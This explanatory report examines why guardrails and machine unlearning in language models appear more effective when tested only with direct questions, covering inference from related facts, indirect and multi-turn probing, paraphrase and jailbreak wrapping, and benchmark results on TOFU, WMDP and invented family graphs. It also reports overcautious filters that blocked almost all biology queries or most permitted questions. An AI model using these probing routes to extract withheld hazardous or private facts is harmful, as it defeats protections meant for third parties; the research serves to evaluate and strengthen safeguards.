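# Why guardrails look more effective when they are tested only on direct questions

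## What do guardrails block, and what does it mean for a fact to be inferable?

A large language model learns some things from its training text that its developer does not want it to pass on, such as private details about people, copyrighted passages, and technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A guardrail withholds this content from users without removing the knowledge from the model. To create guardrails, developers can place instructions before every conversation, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or train the model to refuse certain requests.

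The obvious test of a guardrail is a direct query, which asks for the protected fact itself. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this as common practice, in which researchers prompt the system about content it should suppress and check whether that content appears in the reply.

Testing a guardrail only with direct questions overstates how well it protects a fact. A user who cannot get the fact by asking for it can often work it out from related facts that the guardrail allows the model to state. The evidence comes from experiments on three kinds of safeguard: erasing facts from a model after training, having a model refuse certain questions, and having a model keep secret something in its prompt. Most of the detailed measurements are of erased facts. Erasing a fact and refusing to state it are different interventions, so a figure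 for one does not apply to the other, even where the weakness looks the same.

### Where content can be withheld

When someone types a question into a chat service, the service adds a system prompt, which is text the user normally never sees. The developer may use it to instruct the model to avoid a certain subject. An input filter may also examine the question and block it before it reaches the model, and an output filter can check the model's reply before the user sees it. A filter can be as simple as a list of forbidden words or as complex as a second AI model that separates acceptable text from unacceptable text.

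Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, group prompt instructions and filters as "guardrails". They point out that none of these changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned, so the knowledge stays in the model. A filter may even add knowledge to the system. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter that catches pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system would still contain that knowledge even if the image model did not.

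Unlike the other guardrails in this group, trained refusal changes the model's weights. During later rounds of training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests. This mainly changes how the model responds, and the knowledge behind the answer can survive. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that two small open models still held answers that they often refused to give to open-ended questions. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, recovered a good deal of refused information from models' internal states with simple statistical probes.

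A company can also change which requests a model refuses without changing the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a refusal boundary for GPT-6 Astra that the company can make more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Whatever Fable's safeguards block is therefore still in the model's weights.

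The remaining place to intervene is the weights. Unlearning means changing a model after training so that it no longer holds chosen facts, or no longer states them. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing information from a model from suppressing it in the model's outputs, and they class most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights and delete it like a row in a database. The cleanest form of removal is to train a new model on data without the unwanted material, which is often too expensive. The cheaper methods train the existing model a little further, which makes the unwanted output less likely but doesn't guarantee that it never appears.

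Even a model completely retrained without a particular phone number may still produce it, because the model has seen many other phone numbers. An unlearned model may have lost a fact, partly lost it, or only stopped repeating it. The system prompt, trained refusal and the two filters are not designed to remove facts, so the model still has any it learned.

### Facts as a network

To study what a user can work out, researchers usually write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A set of triples makes a knowledge graph. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, uses a version in which the points of the graph are entities, such as people and places, and the links between them are relations of a stated type. Triples that share an entity are connected, so a chain of links can lead from one fact to another.

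Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give an example from the Harry Potter novels, in which Ron and Ginny Weasley are brother and sister, the children of Arthur and Molly. Let the protected fact be (Ron, sibling of, Ginny). A model that no longer states it may still give out these four:

- (Arthur, father of, Ron)
- (Arthur, father of, Ginny)
- (Molly, mother of, Ron)
- (Molly, mother of, Ginny)

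Anyone who has all four triples can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The two triples about Arthur form one supporting path, a chain of facts that leads to the protected one, and the two about Molly form another. Together they make up the supporting subgraph, which is the set of related triples that a model still outputs and from which someone can infer the protected triple. Withholding one of the triples about Arthur would not help much, because the path through Molly would still show that Ron and Ginny share a parent, although they could then be half-siblings. To block both paths, the developer has to withhold at least one triple from each, and each of those triples is an ordinary fact that a user might want for its own sake.

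Formal deduction rules can handle kinship, but most real inferences are looser. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of inferring that Paris is the capital of France from two other facts: Paris hosts the Élysée Palace, and the palace is the seat of the French government. These facts make the conclusion likely but don't prove it. The Dutch government, for example, sits in The Hague, although the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam. In the paper's other example, a reader might guess that someone is a company's chief executive from reports that this person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions, each of which supports the guess without proving it.

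Inferability is therefore a matter of degree, and Wei and colleagues define it that way. Write *e* for the protected triple and *G* for all the facts that the model still holds after unlearning, each with a measure of how confident the model is in it. A function *f* takes the two and returns a score, *f*(*G*, *e*), for how strongly the facts in *G* support *e*. Unlearning has succeeded to the level γ if

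*f*(*G*, *e*) ≤ γ.

The function *f* represents the reasoning ability of the person trying to recover the fact, so a careful reader can infer a fact that a careless one would miss from the same model. In practice, nobody can list everything a model holds, so the researchers replace *G* with the supporting subgraph they can extract around *e*. For *f*, they use human experts or a judge model, which is a language model that scores whether the evidence it is given is enough to infer the fact.

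Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure, scoring each path by the model's confidence in its least certain fact. If a model is 95% confident that Arthur is Ron's father but only 60% confident that he is Ginny's, the path through Arthur has a confidence of 60%, since the inference needs both facts. In their strictest sense, a fact is gone only when the model's confidence in the fact itself, and in every supporting path they verified beforehand, has fallen to or below a chosen threshold.

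### Three claims about a protected fact

A developer who reports that a system protects a fact could mean any of these:

1. The model will not state the fact.
2. The model does not hold the fact.
3. A user cannot infer the fact from what the model says.

Whether a model states a fact, whether it holds the fact, and whether a user can infer the fact from its answers are separate questions, though they are easily confused. A chatbot whose system prompt forbids it to say whether Ron and Ginny are related may follow that instruction every time. It still holds the fact, and a user can infer it by asking for the names of Arthur Weasley's children. A newly trained model whose training text never called the two siblings might not hold that fact as such, but its answer to the same question about Arthur would still reveal it.

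Bogen and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which the model never contained the fact. A developer retrains a model without one person's data, but the new training data still covers many similar people. A user then supplies some public details about the excluded person, such as an address and an age group, and the model generalises from the data on similar people to produce a correct statement about that person's health.

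A model can also hold facts that a user cannot infer. For example, a user cannot infer a random passcode in a system prompt if the model never reveals any part of it, because no other fact bears on what the passcode is. So it is not a flaw in a guardrail that the knowledge remains in the model, which guardrails are designed to leave in place. Someone who relies on a guardrail cares whether users can get the fact by any route. But if a law requires the deletion of training data, suppressing the output would probably not be enough, as Bogen and colleagues argue.

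A direct query tests only whether the model will state the fact. A refusal doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or is withholding it, or whether its answers to other questions would together reveal it. In Wei and colleagues' definition, the conventional test is the special case where the supporting subgraph contains only the protected triple. Similarly, what Wang and colleagues call superficial unlearning is their own criterion with an empty set of supporting paths. Anyone who relies on the direct test alone is assuming that the protected fact can't be inferred from related ones, which is reasonable for the passcode but wrong for the Weasleys.

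Testing whether a user can infer a fact takes more work. The tester has to ask about related facts, which is called indirect probing, and then check whether a capable reasoner can infer the fact from the answers. Every question in indirect probing can be one that the guardrail is supposed to allow, whereas a jailbreak is a prompt designed to trick a model into answering a question it would normally refuse.

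### Why related content has to stay available

The simplest remedy would be to block the related questions too. A service could refuse to discuss the Weasley family at all, and few people other than readers of the novels would mind. Blocking related questions is much less attractive in a restricted domain, which is a subject where a developer must withhold some content while related content stays available.

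Biology is the clearest current case. Anthropic runs classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and outputs, alongside its Fable models. When a classifier flags something, the service passes the request to a model that is weaker at biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. In the company's own testing, an August 2026 update cut the number of requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Far fewer everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and textbook biology should now be sent there, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still are.

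The line is hard to draw because beneficial and dangerous work overlap so much. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic handles some of this uncertainty with a safety margin, so it also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. A margin around individual requests does not by itself limit what a user can put together from several allowed answers. Widening it enough to do that would bring back the complaints that the August update was meant to address.

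Computer security has the same problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users may now ask this model to find vulnerabilities in software, which defenders need to do, but may not use it to develop exploits for them. These safeguards often withhold help with a task, and a task does not reduce to one triple with a few neighbours, so the Weasley graph is only a rough guide to biology or computer security.

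It fits personal records better. For example, a hospital's assistant may have to tell a clerk which department a patient is due to visit without revealing the diagnosis, but an appointment in the oncology department strongly suggests that the patient has cancer.

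## How effective do prompts and filters look when the question is asked directly?

The tests that made prompts and filters look effective would not have revealed the clerk's guess about the oncology patient. Thaker and colleagues ran an influential set of these tests in *Guardrail Baselines*, comparing guardrails with fine-tuning, the extra training that most unlearning methods rely on. Fine-tuning is expensive because the developer has to build a set of training examples and repeat the work for every model. The researchers tested whether a short instruction or a simple filter could score about as well on three standard benchmarks. They used Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4, which are long out of date, but researchers were still scoring guardrails on two of the three benchmarks in 2026.

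### Harry Potter

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich built the first benchmark in 2023, when they fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books. It has 300 questions, many of them unfinished sentences for the model to complete. GPT-4 scores each reply from 0 to 5 by how familiar it is with the books, so a lower score means better forgetting.

Thaker and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and put a short instruction before each question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the series and not to reveal that it had unlearned anything. This halved the small model's familiarity score, though 20 steps of fine-tuning still did better. The next larger Llama 2 model, with the same instruction, did better than the small model after those 20 steps, and GPT-4 did better than every Llama 2 model, fine-tuned or not. Larger models tend to follow instructions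 more reliably, which probably explains the trend. The paper acknowledges that the comparison with fine-tuning isn't like-for-like, because the fine-tuned model was the small one.

The instruction also hurt performance on unrelated tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the right ending from four, the small model's accuracy fell from 58% to 19%, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only two points. On two of the three other general tests, the instruction made little difference.

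Some direct questions still got past the guardrails. When the researchers asked which potion gives the drinker another person's appearance, the small model replied that it wasn't sure it had heard of such a thing, then named Polyjuice Potion.

### TOFU

The second benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), has 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Researchers first train a model on all 4,000 questions and answers, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The questions about those authors form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set, which the model should still answer correctly.

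Here the one-line instruction did not change the model's answers, so Thaker and colleagues tried output filters. In one version, GPT-4 checked each answer for information about anyone on a list of authors, and the system replaced any answer that contained it with a fixed refusal. This filter withheld 95% of the answers about the listed authors when the list had 2 names, 97.5% when it had 10 and 92.2% when it had 20, while users still got correct answers to over 99% of the other questions. Untrained Llama 2, a weaker model, did much worse as a filter. With 10 names on the list, it blocked nearly everything, and users got correct answers to only about 10% of the permitted questions.

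A filter that used no AI, only a plain search for the authors' names, withheld 100%, 94% and 92% of the forbidden answers and none of the permitted ones. In the follow-up *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) searched the question as well as the answer, which raised the figures to 100%, 100% and 99.7%. One question-answer pair in the largest set got through because it contained only the author's surname.

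A name search does well on TOFU because almost every question and answer pair contains one author's full name. It would protect a real person poorly, because users can describe that person in many other ways. Since a filter can reach the GPT-4 filter's 95% by spotting names, that score does not show whether the GPT-4 filter would recognize someone who is described but not named.

### WMDP

The third benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of expert-level multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, used as a proxy for knowledge that could help an attacker. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. A good safeguard should lower accuracy to about that level without changing accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

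For the prompt, Thaker and colleagues told the model to answer incorrectly if the question could be used to create a weapon. They filtered the input rather than the output, because the model's reply is a single letter, which is too little to filter on. They used Llama 2 to check whether a question was about biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If a question was about either subject but would not suit such an exam, the system told the main model to give a random wrong answer.

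The table gives accuracy in percent. RMU, the fine-tuning method that the WMDP paper proposed, disrupts the model's internal representations of the hazardous topics.

| Safeguard | Biology (lower is better) | Cybersecurity (lower is better) | Chemistry (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |
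| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |

The input filter did better than RMU in chemistry, where RMU changed nothing, and clearly worse in the other two subjects. The filter reduced accuracy less on related, permitted material. Accuracy on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 48.2% with the filter, and to 25.9% with RMU. But the model behind the filter still answered nearly half of the hazardous biology questions correctly, even though the test asked them directly.

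Thaker and colleagues did not test reworded questions, although they note that even harmless rewording might complicate the results. Another of their findings suggests that format matters a great deal. They trained a classifier on WMDP's collection of texts about the hazardous topics, and it did no better than chance at recognising the benchmark's questions. When they trained it on half of the questions instead, it lowered biology accuracy on the other half to 31.7%, about the same as RMU.

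ECO is a guardrail that classifies each question and scrambles the numerical form of the forbidden ones before the model processes them. Its first version classified the WMDP and MMLU questions perfectly. In the follow-up, Thaker and colleagues traced this to the testing software, which opens each question with a line naming its subject. The word "college" appeared in that line for the permitted questions but not for the hazardous ones. Without the line, the classifier's accuracy was 37%, worse than random.

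### The honest but curious user

*Guardrail Baselines* uses a threat model (a description of what an attacker can do) in which the attacker can reach the model only through the company's interface and sees only its current answers. Thaker and colleagues call this attacker an "honest but curious" user. The user asks ordinary questions like those in the benchmark, including questions about the protected material, but does not write jailbreaks or choose questions based on earlier answers.

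This was a reasonable choice for the paper's purpose. Developers of fine-tuning methods were claiming success on these same questions, and the benchmarks measured only the models' answers. If a simple filter gets a similar score under the same conditions, the score can't be evidence that fine-tuning removed the knowledge. Limiting the user to the company's interface also made sense for deletion requests, because unlearning can't change copies of the earlier weights that people already have. Other researchers had already shown that forgetting produced by fine-tuning was easy to undo, so there was little reason to hold guardrails to a stricter standard.

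The same choice means that the scores cannot measure protection against inference. Someone trying to find out whether Ron and Ginny are related would probably ask who Ron's father is, learn that it is Arthur, and then ask about Arthur's other children. The threat model rules out using one answer to choose the next question. It would allow a list of related questions written in advance, but that would not change the scores, because the benchmarks mark each answer separately without checking what several answers reveal together.

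The benchmarks also block whole subjects. The Harry Potter instruction covers both Arthur Weasley and his children. TOFU's forget set includes every question about a forgotten author, and the remaining authors were invented separately. Without related facts that the model may share, these tests can hardly show whether permitted answers leak protected facts. WMDP comes closer to a restricted domain because college biology stays available while expert biology is restricted. However, its standard score counts correct multiple-choice answers, and only later work used WMDP questions to measure what permitted answers give away.

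Thaker and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They do not present prompts and filters as a universal solution to unlearning, and they warn that prompts may be especially open to jailbreaks. They ask for metrics that distinguish guardrails from fine-tuning, and for benchmarks whose facts depend on one another, so that sorting forbidden questions from permitted ones is no longer trivial. It would be unfair to fault the paper for leaving out inference, but because it does, it would be a mistake to quote its 95% as the chance that a fact stays secret.

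In the follow-up, Thaker and colleagues tested a simple version of such a dependency. They joined two TOFU questions into one request, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author, without requiring any inference or trying to trick the model. The model should answer only the second question. With ECO, it mostly refused the whole request, and in one case it answered both parts and named the forgotten author.

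### Tests since 2025

Recent work on prompts and filters has varied the wording of questions much more than what they ask for. The most thorough example is *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026), which sorts the material to be forgotten into topics and has a language model write a refusal rule for each one. The system then compares incoming questions with the nearest rules, either in a separate filter or through the system prompt. With the open model Qwen3-14B, the filter refused 94% to 96% of the questions in each WMDP subject and only 3.3% of those in MMLU. Pan and Wang also ran the WMDP filter from *Guardrail Baselines* on the same model, and it refused 47% of the questions in biology, 60% in cybersecurity and 76% in chemistry, along with 28% of those in MMLU.

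Pan and Wang then paraphrased the TOFU questions, translated them, and wrapped them in two common kinds of jailbreak. An older kind of classifier refused every question about the two forgotten authors in English but only 20% of them in Russian, while ICCU refused them all in both tests with at most one exception. These checks are useful, but a question in Russian still asks for the protected fact. The TOFU test also includes no neighbouring facts that ICCU is allowed to reveal, because Pan and Wang count an author's birthplace, parents and books as part of what the system must withhold.

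*GUARD* (2025) also uses TOFU to score a method that restricts the model's output during generation, with output filtering as a baseline. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) builds on TOFU by adding paraphrased questions, because reusing the training questions in the test may inflate scores.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) are a partial exception. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, they tested guardrails on what they call indirect questions. For example, one of TOFU's invented authors is Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer. The indirect question asks about the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books, without giving the author's name. ECO had looked effective on the direct questions, but on the indirect ones it reduced leakage by only 11.2% compared with the unprotected model. RMU reduced it by 6.7%, and the researchers'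 own method, CURE, by 69.2%. CURE checks a draft answer against a list of protected facts and rewrites it if it finds a match.

This large gap comes from removing a name. It doesn't measure inference from several answers, because each indirect question is a reworded direct query, and a single reply reveals the fact. A method like CURE could catch the fact in that reply. If a user has to combine several replies to infer the fact, the individual replies may not match anything on the list.

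Kim and colleagues also found that a low WMDP score doesn't necessarily mean the model refused cleanly. With ECO in place, the model they tested chose one of the four listed options on fewer than 2% of the biology questions. Its accuracy was close to zero largely because it had stopped giving usable answers.

The evidence on follow-up questions comes from research on unlearning. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, used a fine-tuning method called gradient ascent to push a Llama 3 model away from the right answers to WMDP's biology questions. Accuracy fell from 67% to 25%, which looks like complete forgetting, but rose to 41% when they asked the model to reconsider. In another test, they told the model that its first answer was wrong and removed that option. It then chose correctly among the other three 68% of the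 time, about twice the rate of guessing. Accuracy barely changed when they asked an RMU version of the same model to reconsider. These figures don't apply directly to guardrails, because a filter that refuses a question leaves the user with no first answer to challenge, but they do show how much a test can miss when it stops after one question.

Unlearning benchmarks now also use chained questions, which need several facts in sequence. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares these with questions that need only one fact. For most of the models it covers, the chained questions recovered supposedly erased knowledge more often.

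## How can a blocked fact be deduced from facts that are still available?

A chained question can recover an erased fact only if the tester has thought of the right chain. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, first posted in October 2024, Ruihan Wu and colleagues instead listed the facts that a model still held after unlearning, along with rules that connect such facts, and calculated everything that followed from them. If the erased fact was among the results, someone could still deduce it, even if no test question had led to it.

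Wu and colleagues tested only unlearning, not filters or refusals. Although the amount of damage unlearning did to other facts doesn't apply to guardrails, the logic does, because it depends only on which facts the system still gives out.

### From two facts to a third

A rule is an if-then statement about triples, in which letters stand for any person. The paper's main example relies on this one:

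If (*x*, husband, *y*) and (*z*, father, *y*), then (*x*, child, *z*).

Suppose a model has to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. After unlearning, it no longer outputs the triple (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), but it still gives the same man's name for Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. With Camila as *x*, this man as *y* and Wyatt as *z*, both conditions of the rule hold, and its conclusion is the fact the model was supposed to forget.

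The developer can break this derivation by removing just one of the two supporting facts, and logically either will do. A user who doesn't know whom Camila married can't connect her to Wyatt's father, and a user who doesn't know who Wyatt's father is can't connect Camila's husband to Wyatt.

There may be other ways to deduce the erased fact, however. If the model also outputs that Wyatt's mother is Camila, the erased fact follows from that alone. It also follows if the model outputs that Camila has a daughter and that Wyatt is the daughter's brother, as long as siblings always share both parents. Removing the fact about the husband would not block either deduction.

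Wu and colleagues cover every derivation at once by using the deductive closure, Ω(*K*, *R*), which is everything that follows from a set of facts *K* under a set of rules *R*. You can find it by applying every rule wherever its conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new appears. If *K* contains only the facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, and *R* contains only the rule above, the closure consists of those two facts and (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross).

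Now write *k* for the target fact and *U* for all the facts that the model has lost through unlearning. Superficial unlearning requires only that *k* is in *U*. Deep unlearning requires that

*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*),

where *K* \ *U* means the facts that are left. In words, the target must not follow from what the model still holds.

A set of facts is a minimal deep unlearning set if removing them all achieves deep unlearning, but restoring any one of them makes the target deducible again. If the derivation through the husband is the only one, Camila's case has two such sets, each containing the target and one of the two supporting facts. A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest one for its target, because removing one fact that supports several derivations may make it unnecessary to remove several others.

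### Scoring a small family

Because there are several correct ways to forget a fact, a fair score can't compare a method with a single model answer. Take an invented family in which Ana and Ben have two children, Cleo and Dan. The model must forget the first of these facts:

1. (Ana, child, Cleo)
2. (Ana, husband, Ben)
3. (Cleo, father, Ben)
4. (Ana, child, Dan)
5. (Dan, sister, Cleo)

It also holds five facts about the family's jobs and birthplaces, numbered 6 to 10, which support no deductions. There are two rules, the one about husbands and fathers and a second one about sisters:

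If (*x*, child, *w*) and (*w*, sister, *z*), then (*x*, child, *z*).

Facts 2 and 3 imply the target by the first rule, and facts 4 and 5 imply it by the second. Deep unlearning therefore has to remove fact 1 along with one fact from each pair. There are four minimal sets that do this: {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 5}.

Recall measures how much of a minimal set the method removed, using whichever set gives the method the best score:

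recall = max over *U*\* of |*U* ∩ *U*\*| / |*U*\*|.

Here *U*\* ranges over the minimal sets, and the vertical bars mean the number of facts in a set. Accuracy measures how many of the other facts survived:

accuracy = |(*K* \ *U*\*) \ *U*| / |*K* \ *U*\*|,

with *U*\* now fixed as the minimal set that gave the best recall. Since every minimal set in this family has three facts, accuracy is out of the remaining seven.

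| Facts removed | Recall | Accuracy | Can a user still deduce the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 7/7 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 6 | 2/3 | 6/7 | Yes, from facts 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 3/3 | 7/7 | No |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3/3 | 5/7 | No |

The first row shows superficial unlearning. The model no longer states the fact but has lost nothing else, so it would get a perfect score on a test of the direct question and some unrelated ones. The method in the last row achieves deep unlearning, but it also removes two facts that the model could have kept.

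Recall reaches 1 exactly when the target is no longer deducible. Any lower score means that at least one derivation is intact, and one is all a user needs. In the second row the method has removed two of the three facts it needed to, yet facts 4 and 5 still give the target with certainty. So a recall of two-thirds doesn't mean that the fact is two-thirds protected. (The word can also mislead in another way. Wei and colleagues use "recall" for the share of supporting facts that survive unlearning, so in their results a lower figure is better.)

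Derivations can also take several steps. If the model also holds the fact (Dan, father, Ben), removing facts 1, 3 and 4 is no longer enough. A user can combine this fact with fact 2 to recover fact 4, that Dan is Ana's child, and then combine fact 4 with fact 5 to reach Cleo. A developer who checked only for pairs of facts that directly imply the target would miss this.

### Finding the minimal sets

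The minimal sets are easy to list by hand for ten facts. But each further independent derivation from two facts doubles the number of sets, so ten such derivations would give 1,024. Finding the set that best matches what a method removed can be NP-hard, so no known procedure solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Wu and colleagues therefore generate a sample of minimal sets. Their algorithm starts with a removal list that contains only the target fact. For each way the rules could produce that fact, it adds one of the required conditions to the list, unless one is already there. The added facts may themselves be deducible, as Dan's was, so the algorithm repeats this step for them. It then takes facts off the list until every remaining one is necessary. Repeating the process with different choices produces different sets.

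For more than half of the target facts in the data, the algorithm found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. If it missed some, the reported recall could be too low but not too high, because a missed set might have been a better match. Unlearning could therefore look worse than it was, but finding this many different sets makes a large error less likely.

### What happened when models had to forget one fact

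Wu and colleagues built a dataset called EDU-RELAT about 100 fictitious people. It has 400 facts about family relationships, 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 deduction rules. The family network covers four generations, and couples have between one and four children. Since the people are invented, the models could not have learned about them beforehand. The researchers taught the facts to four open models by fine-tuning, then made each model forget 55 family facts, one at a time, with five facts for each of 11 types of relationship.

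They compared four unlearning methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, pushing the model away from the target fact.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the target less likely, but limits how far the model can move from its original state.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the target until the copy overfits to it, then shifts the original model's weights in the opposite direction.
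- WHP, the method that Eldan and Russinovich developed for the Harry Potter books, uses a similar overfitted copy to adjust the probabilities of the model's next words.

Each method has a strength setting. A stronger setting removes more of the facts that support the target, but also more of those that don't. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers tried a range of settings and recorded the model's accuracy once recall reached at least 0.8. The table gives the averages in percent.

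| Model (billions of weights) | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | WHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5) | 66 | 53 | 56 | 13 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3) | 62 | 41 | 56 | 21 |
| Llama 2 (7) | 77 | 69 | 64 | 7 |
| Llama 3 (8) | 72 | 74 | 63 | 19 |

Even the best result, 77%, means that the model loses 23% of the facts it should have kept, or roughly 160 of the 700 facts in the dataset, to forget one. Gentler settings did less damage but left more of the supporting facts in place. When the researchers required at least 80% accuracy, gradient ascent reached an average recall of 0.75 on Llama 2 and 0.73 on Llama 3, compared with 0.70 and 0.44 for NPO and 0.58 and 0.48 for the task vector method.

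The thresholds are lenient, too. If recall for a fact is 0.8, the fact can still be deduced, unless the algorithm missed a better-matching set. Wu and colleagues call an accuracy of 0.8 a large loss for removing a single fact, since a developer would usually have many to remove.

WHP did so badly because its recall stopped rising at a low level. It suppresses only the words to which the overfitted copy assigns a higher probability than the original model does. Once those words are suppressed, a stronger setting changes nothing, and the researchers could not raise recall further even with a setting of 100 million.

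Superficial unlearning was much easier. Gradient ascent could remove the target itself without a significant loss of accuracy. The difficulty came from also having to remove the supporting facts, and one target could have more than ten.

The damage was greatest among facts closely related to the target. At a recall of at least 0.8, gradient ascent left the two Llama models with over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the other family facts were more likely to be affected because they are similar to the targets. Users of a restricted domain are also most likely to need these closely related facts.

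A guardrail doesn't have this particular problem. A filter that blocks questions about Ana's marriage doesn't change what the model knows about Ben's job, so what users lose depends on which questions the developer blocks and how well the filter recognises them. The losses in the table therefore don't measure the effects of filters or refusals. The failure of superficial unlearning is more relevant, because refusing to name Camila's child also leaves the supporting facts in place.

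### What the rules leave out

Wu and colleagues calculated what a user with the right rules could infer, but did not ask people or models to carry out the deductions. The result may be more than most users would notice. It can also be less than a user could reasonably guess, because the calculation counts only conclusions that are certain.

Outside the dataset, even the rule about Camila is not certain. Her husband could have had Wyatt with someone else, which would make her his stepmother. EDU-RELAT also contains clues that the rules can't express. Children take their father's surname, and most are born in the same state as their parents. A user who learns that Camila's husband has the surname Ross has some reason to suspect that Wyatt Ross is her son, even if the model has forgotten who Wyatt's father is. Under the recall score, this derivation would count as broken.

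Wei and colleagues, including Wu and her co-author Kamalika Chaudhuri, later argued that the original approach's fixed, deterministic rules limit its practical use. Such rules would not count looser evidence, like the palace that pointed to Paris as the capital of France.

The kinship rules also cover a limited range of reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tests six logical forms, including one that identifies what two statements have in common. For example, if Tom can swim and play cricket, and Jack can run and play cricket, then both can play cricket. A list of kinship rules would not include this inference, because it does not depend on how people are related.

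Families are convenient for this kind of research because many facts can be deduced from a few relationships. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), which trains models on 1,000 synthetic families to study a different problem, calls family relations a "minimal, closed-world system". In such a system, the researchers know every fact and rule. The developer of a public chatbot lacks that complete knowledge, and users bring facts of their own. For example, someone who has read Camila's wedding announcement already has one of the two supporting facts and needs only the other from the model.

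A later version of the paper by Wu and colleagues partly addresses this by adding MQuAKE, an existing dataset of real-world facts. It also renames the family dataset Eval-DU. The methods again either left the target deducible or removed too many unrelated facts. However, the deductions in MQuAKE take only one step, so the longer derivations still come from invented families.

How a model learned its facts also affects how hard they are to remove. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) varied the wording and grouping of the facts in Eval-DU before trying to remove some of them. Unlearning was harder when the model had seen the target facts in several wordings. It was also much harder when a target shared a passage with facts the model was supposed to keep, though somewhat easier if each fact in the passage had its own sentence. These tests measured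 whether the model could still complete a fact, not whether a user could deduce it. But the original experiment taught its facts as questions and answers, while a real biography mixes facts together, so the losses on real text could be worse.

The four models in the original experiment were small even for 2024. The larger two generally kept more of their other facts at the same recall, and Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models may better capture how facts relate to one another. If so, current models might keep even more. Later work with the same dataset, EDU-RELAT, has not always tested this. For example, *LUNE* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method that needs less computation, used Mistral-7B, which is about the same size as the two Llamas.

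More recently, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, two much larger models from 2026, on facts from the Harry Potter novels that the models already knew. When they removed only the target fact, it could still be inferred from the facts around it. Their remedy chooses among the possible cuts by looking for a minimal set of supporting facts to remove. The weakness therefore also affects larger models and facts that researchers have not just taught them. However, Wang and colleagues also studied unlearning, and most of the relationships in their examples are again between family members.

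## How far does measured effectiveness fall when related facts are counted?

Supporting facts are easy to find in a family tree, where a few types of relation connect everyone. Wei and colleagues looked for them among real facts about places, companies, buildings and careers. They gave each unlearning method two scores. The first covers only the fact that the model had to forget, as a direct query would, and the second also counts the related facts that the model still holds. The direct test overstates success by the difference between the two scores.

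This test and the related benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 evaluated only unlearning, although at least one of the related benchmarks included a simple prompt for comparison. The results may not apply to guardrails.

### Building the supporting subgraph

Wei and colleagues took their facts from YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph that draws on Wikipedia, Wikidata and the dictionary database WordNet. It has over a million triples, 123,182 entities and 37 types of relation. Language models train on Wikipedia, so they have probably learned many of these facts already and don't need to be taught them first, unlike the facts about invented families that Wu and colleagues used. Wei and colleagues used two small open models, Meta's Llama3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they chose 200 target triples to which it already assigned high confidence.

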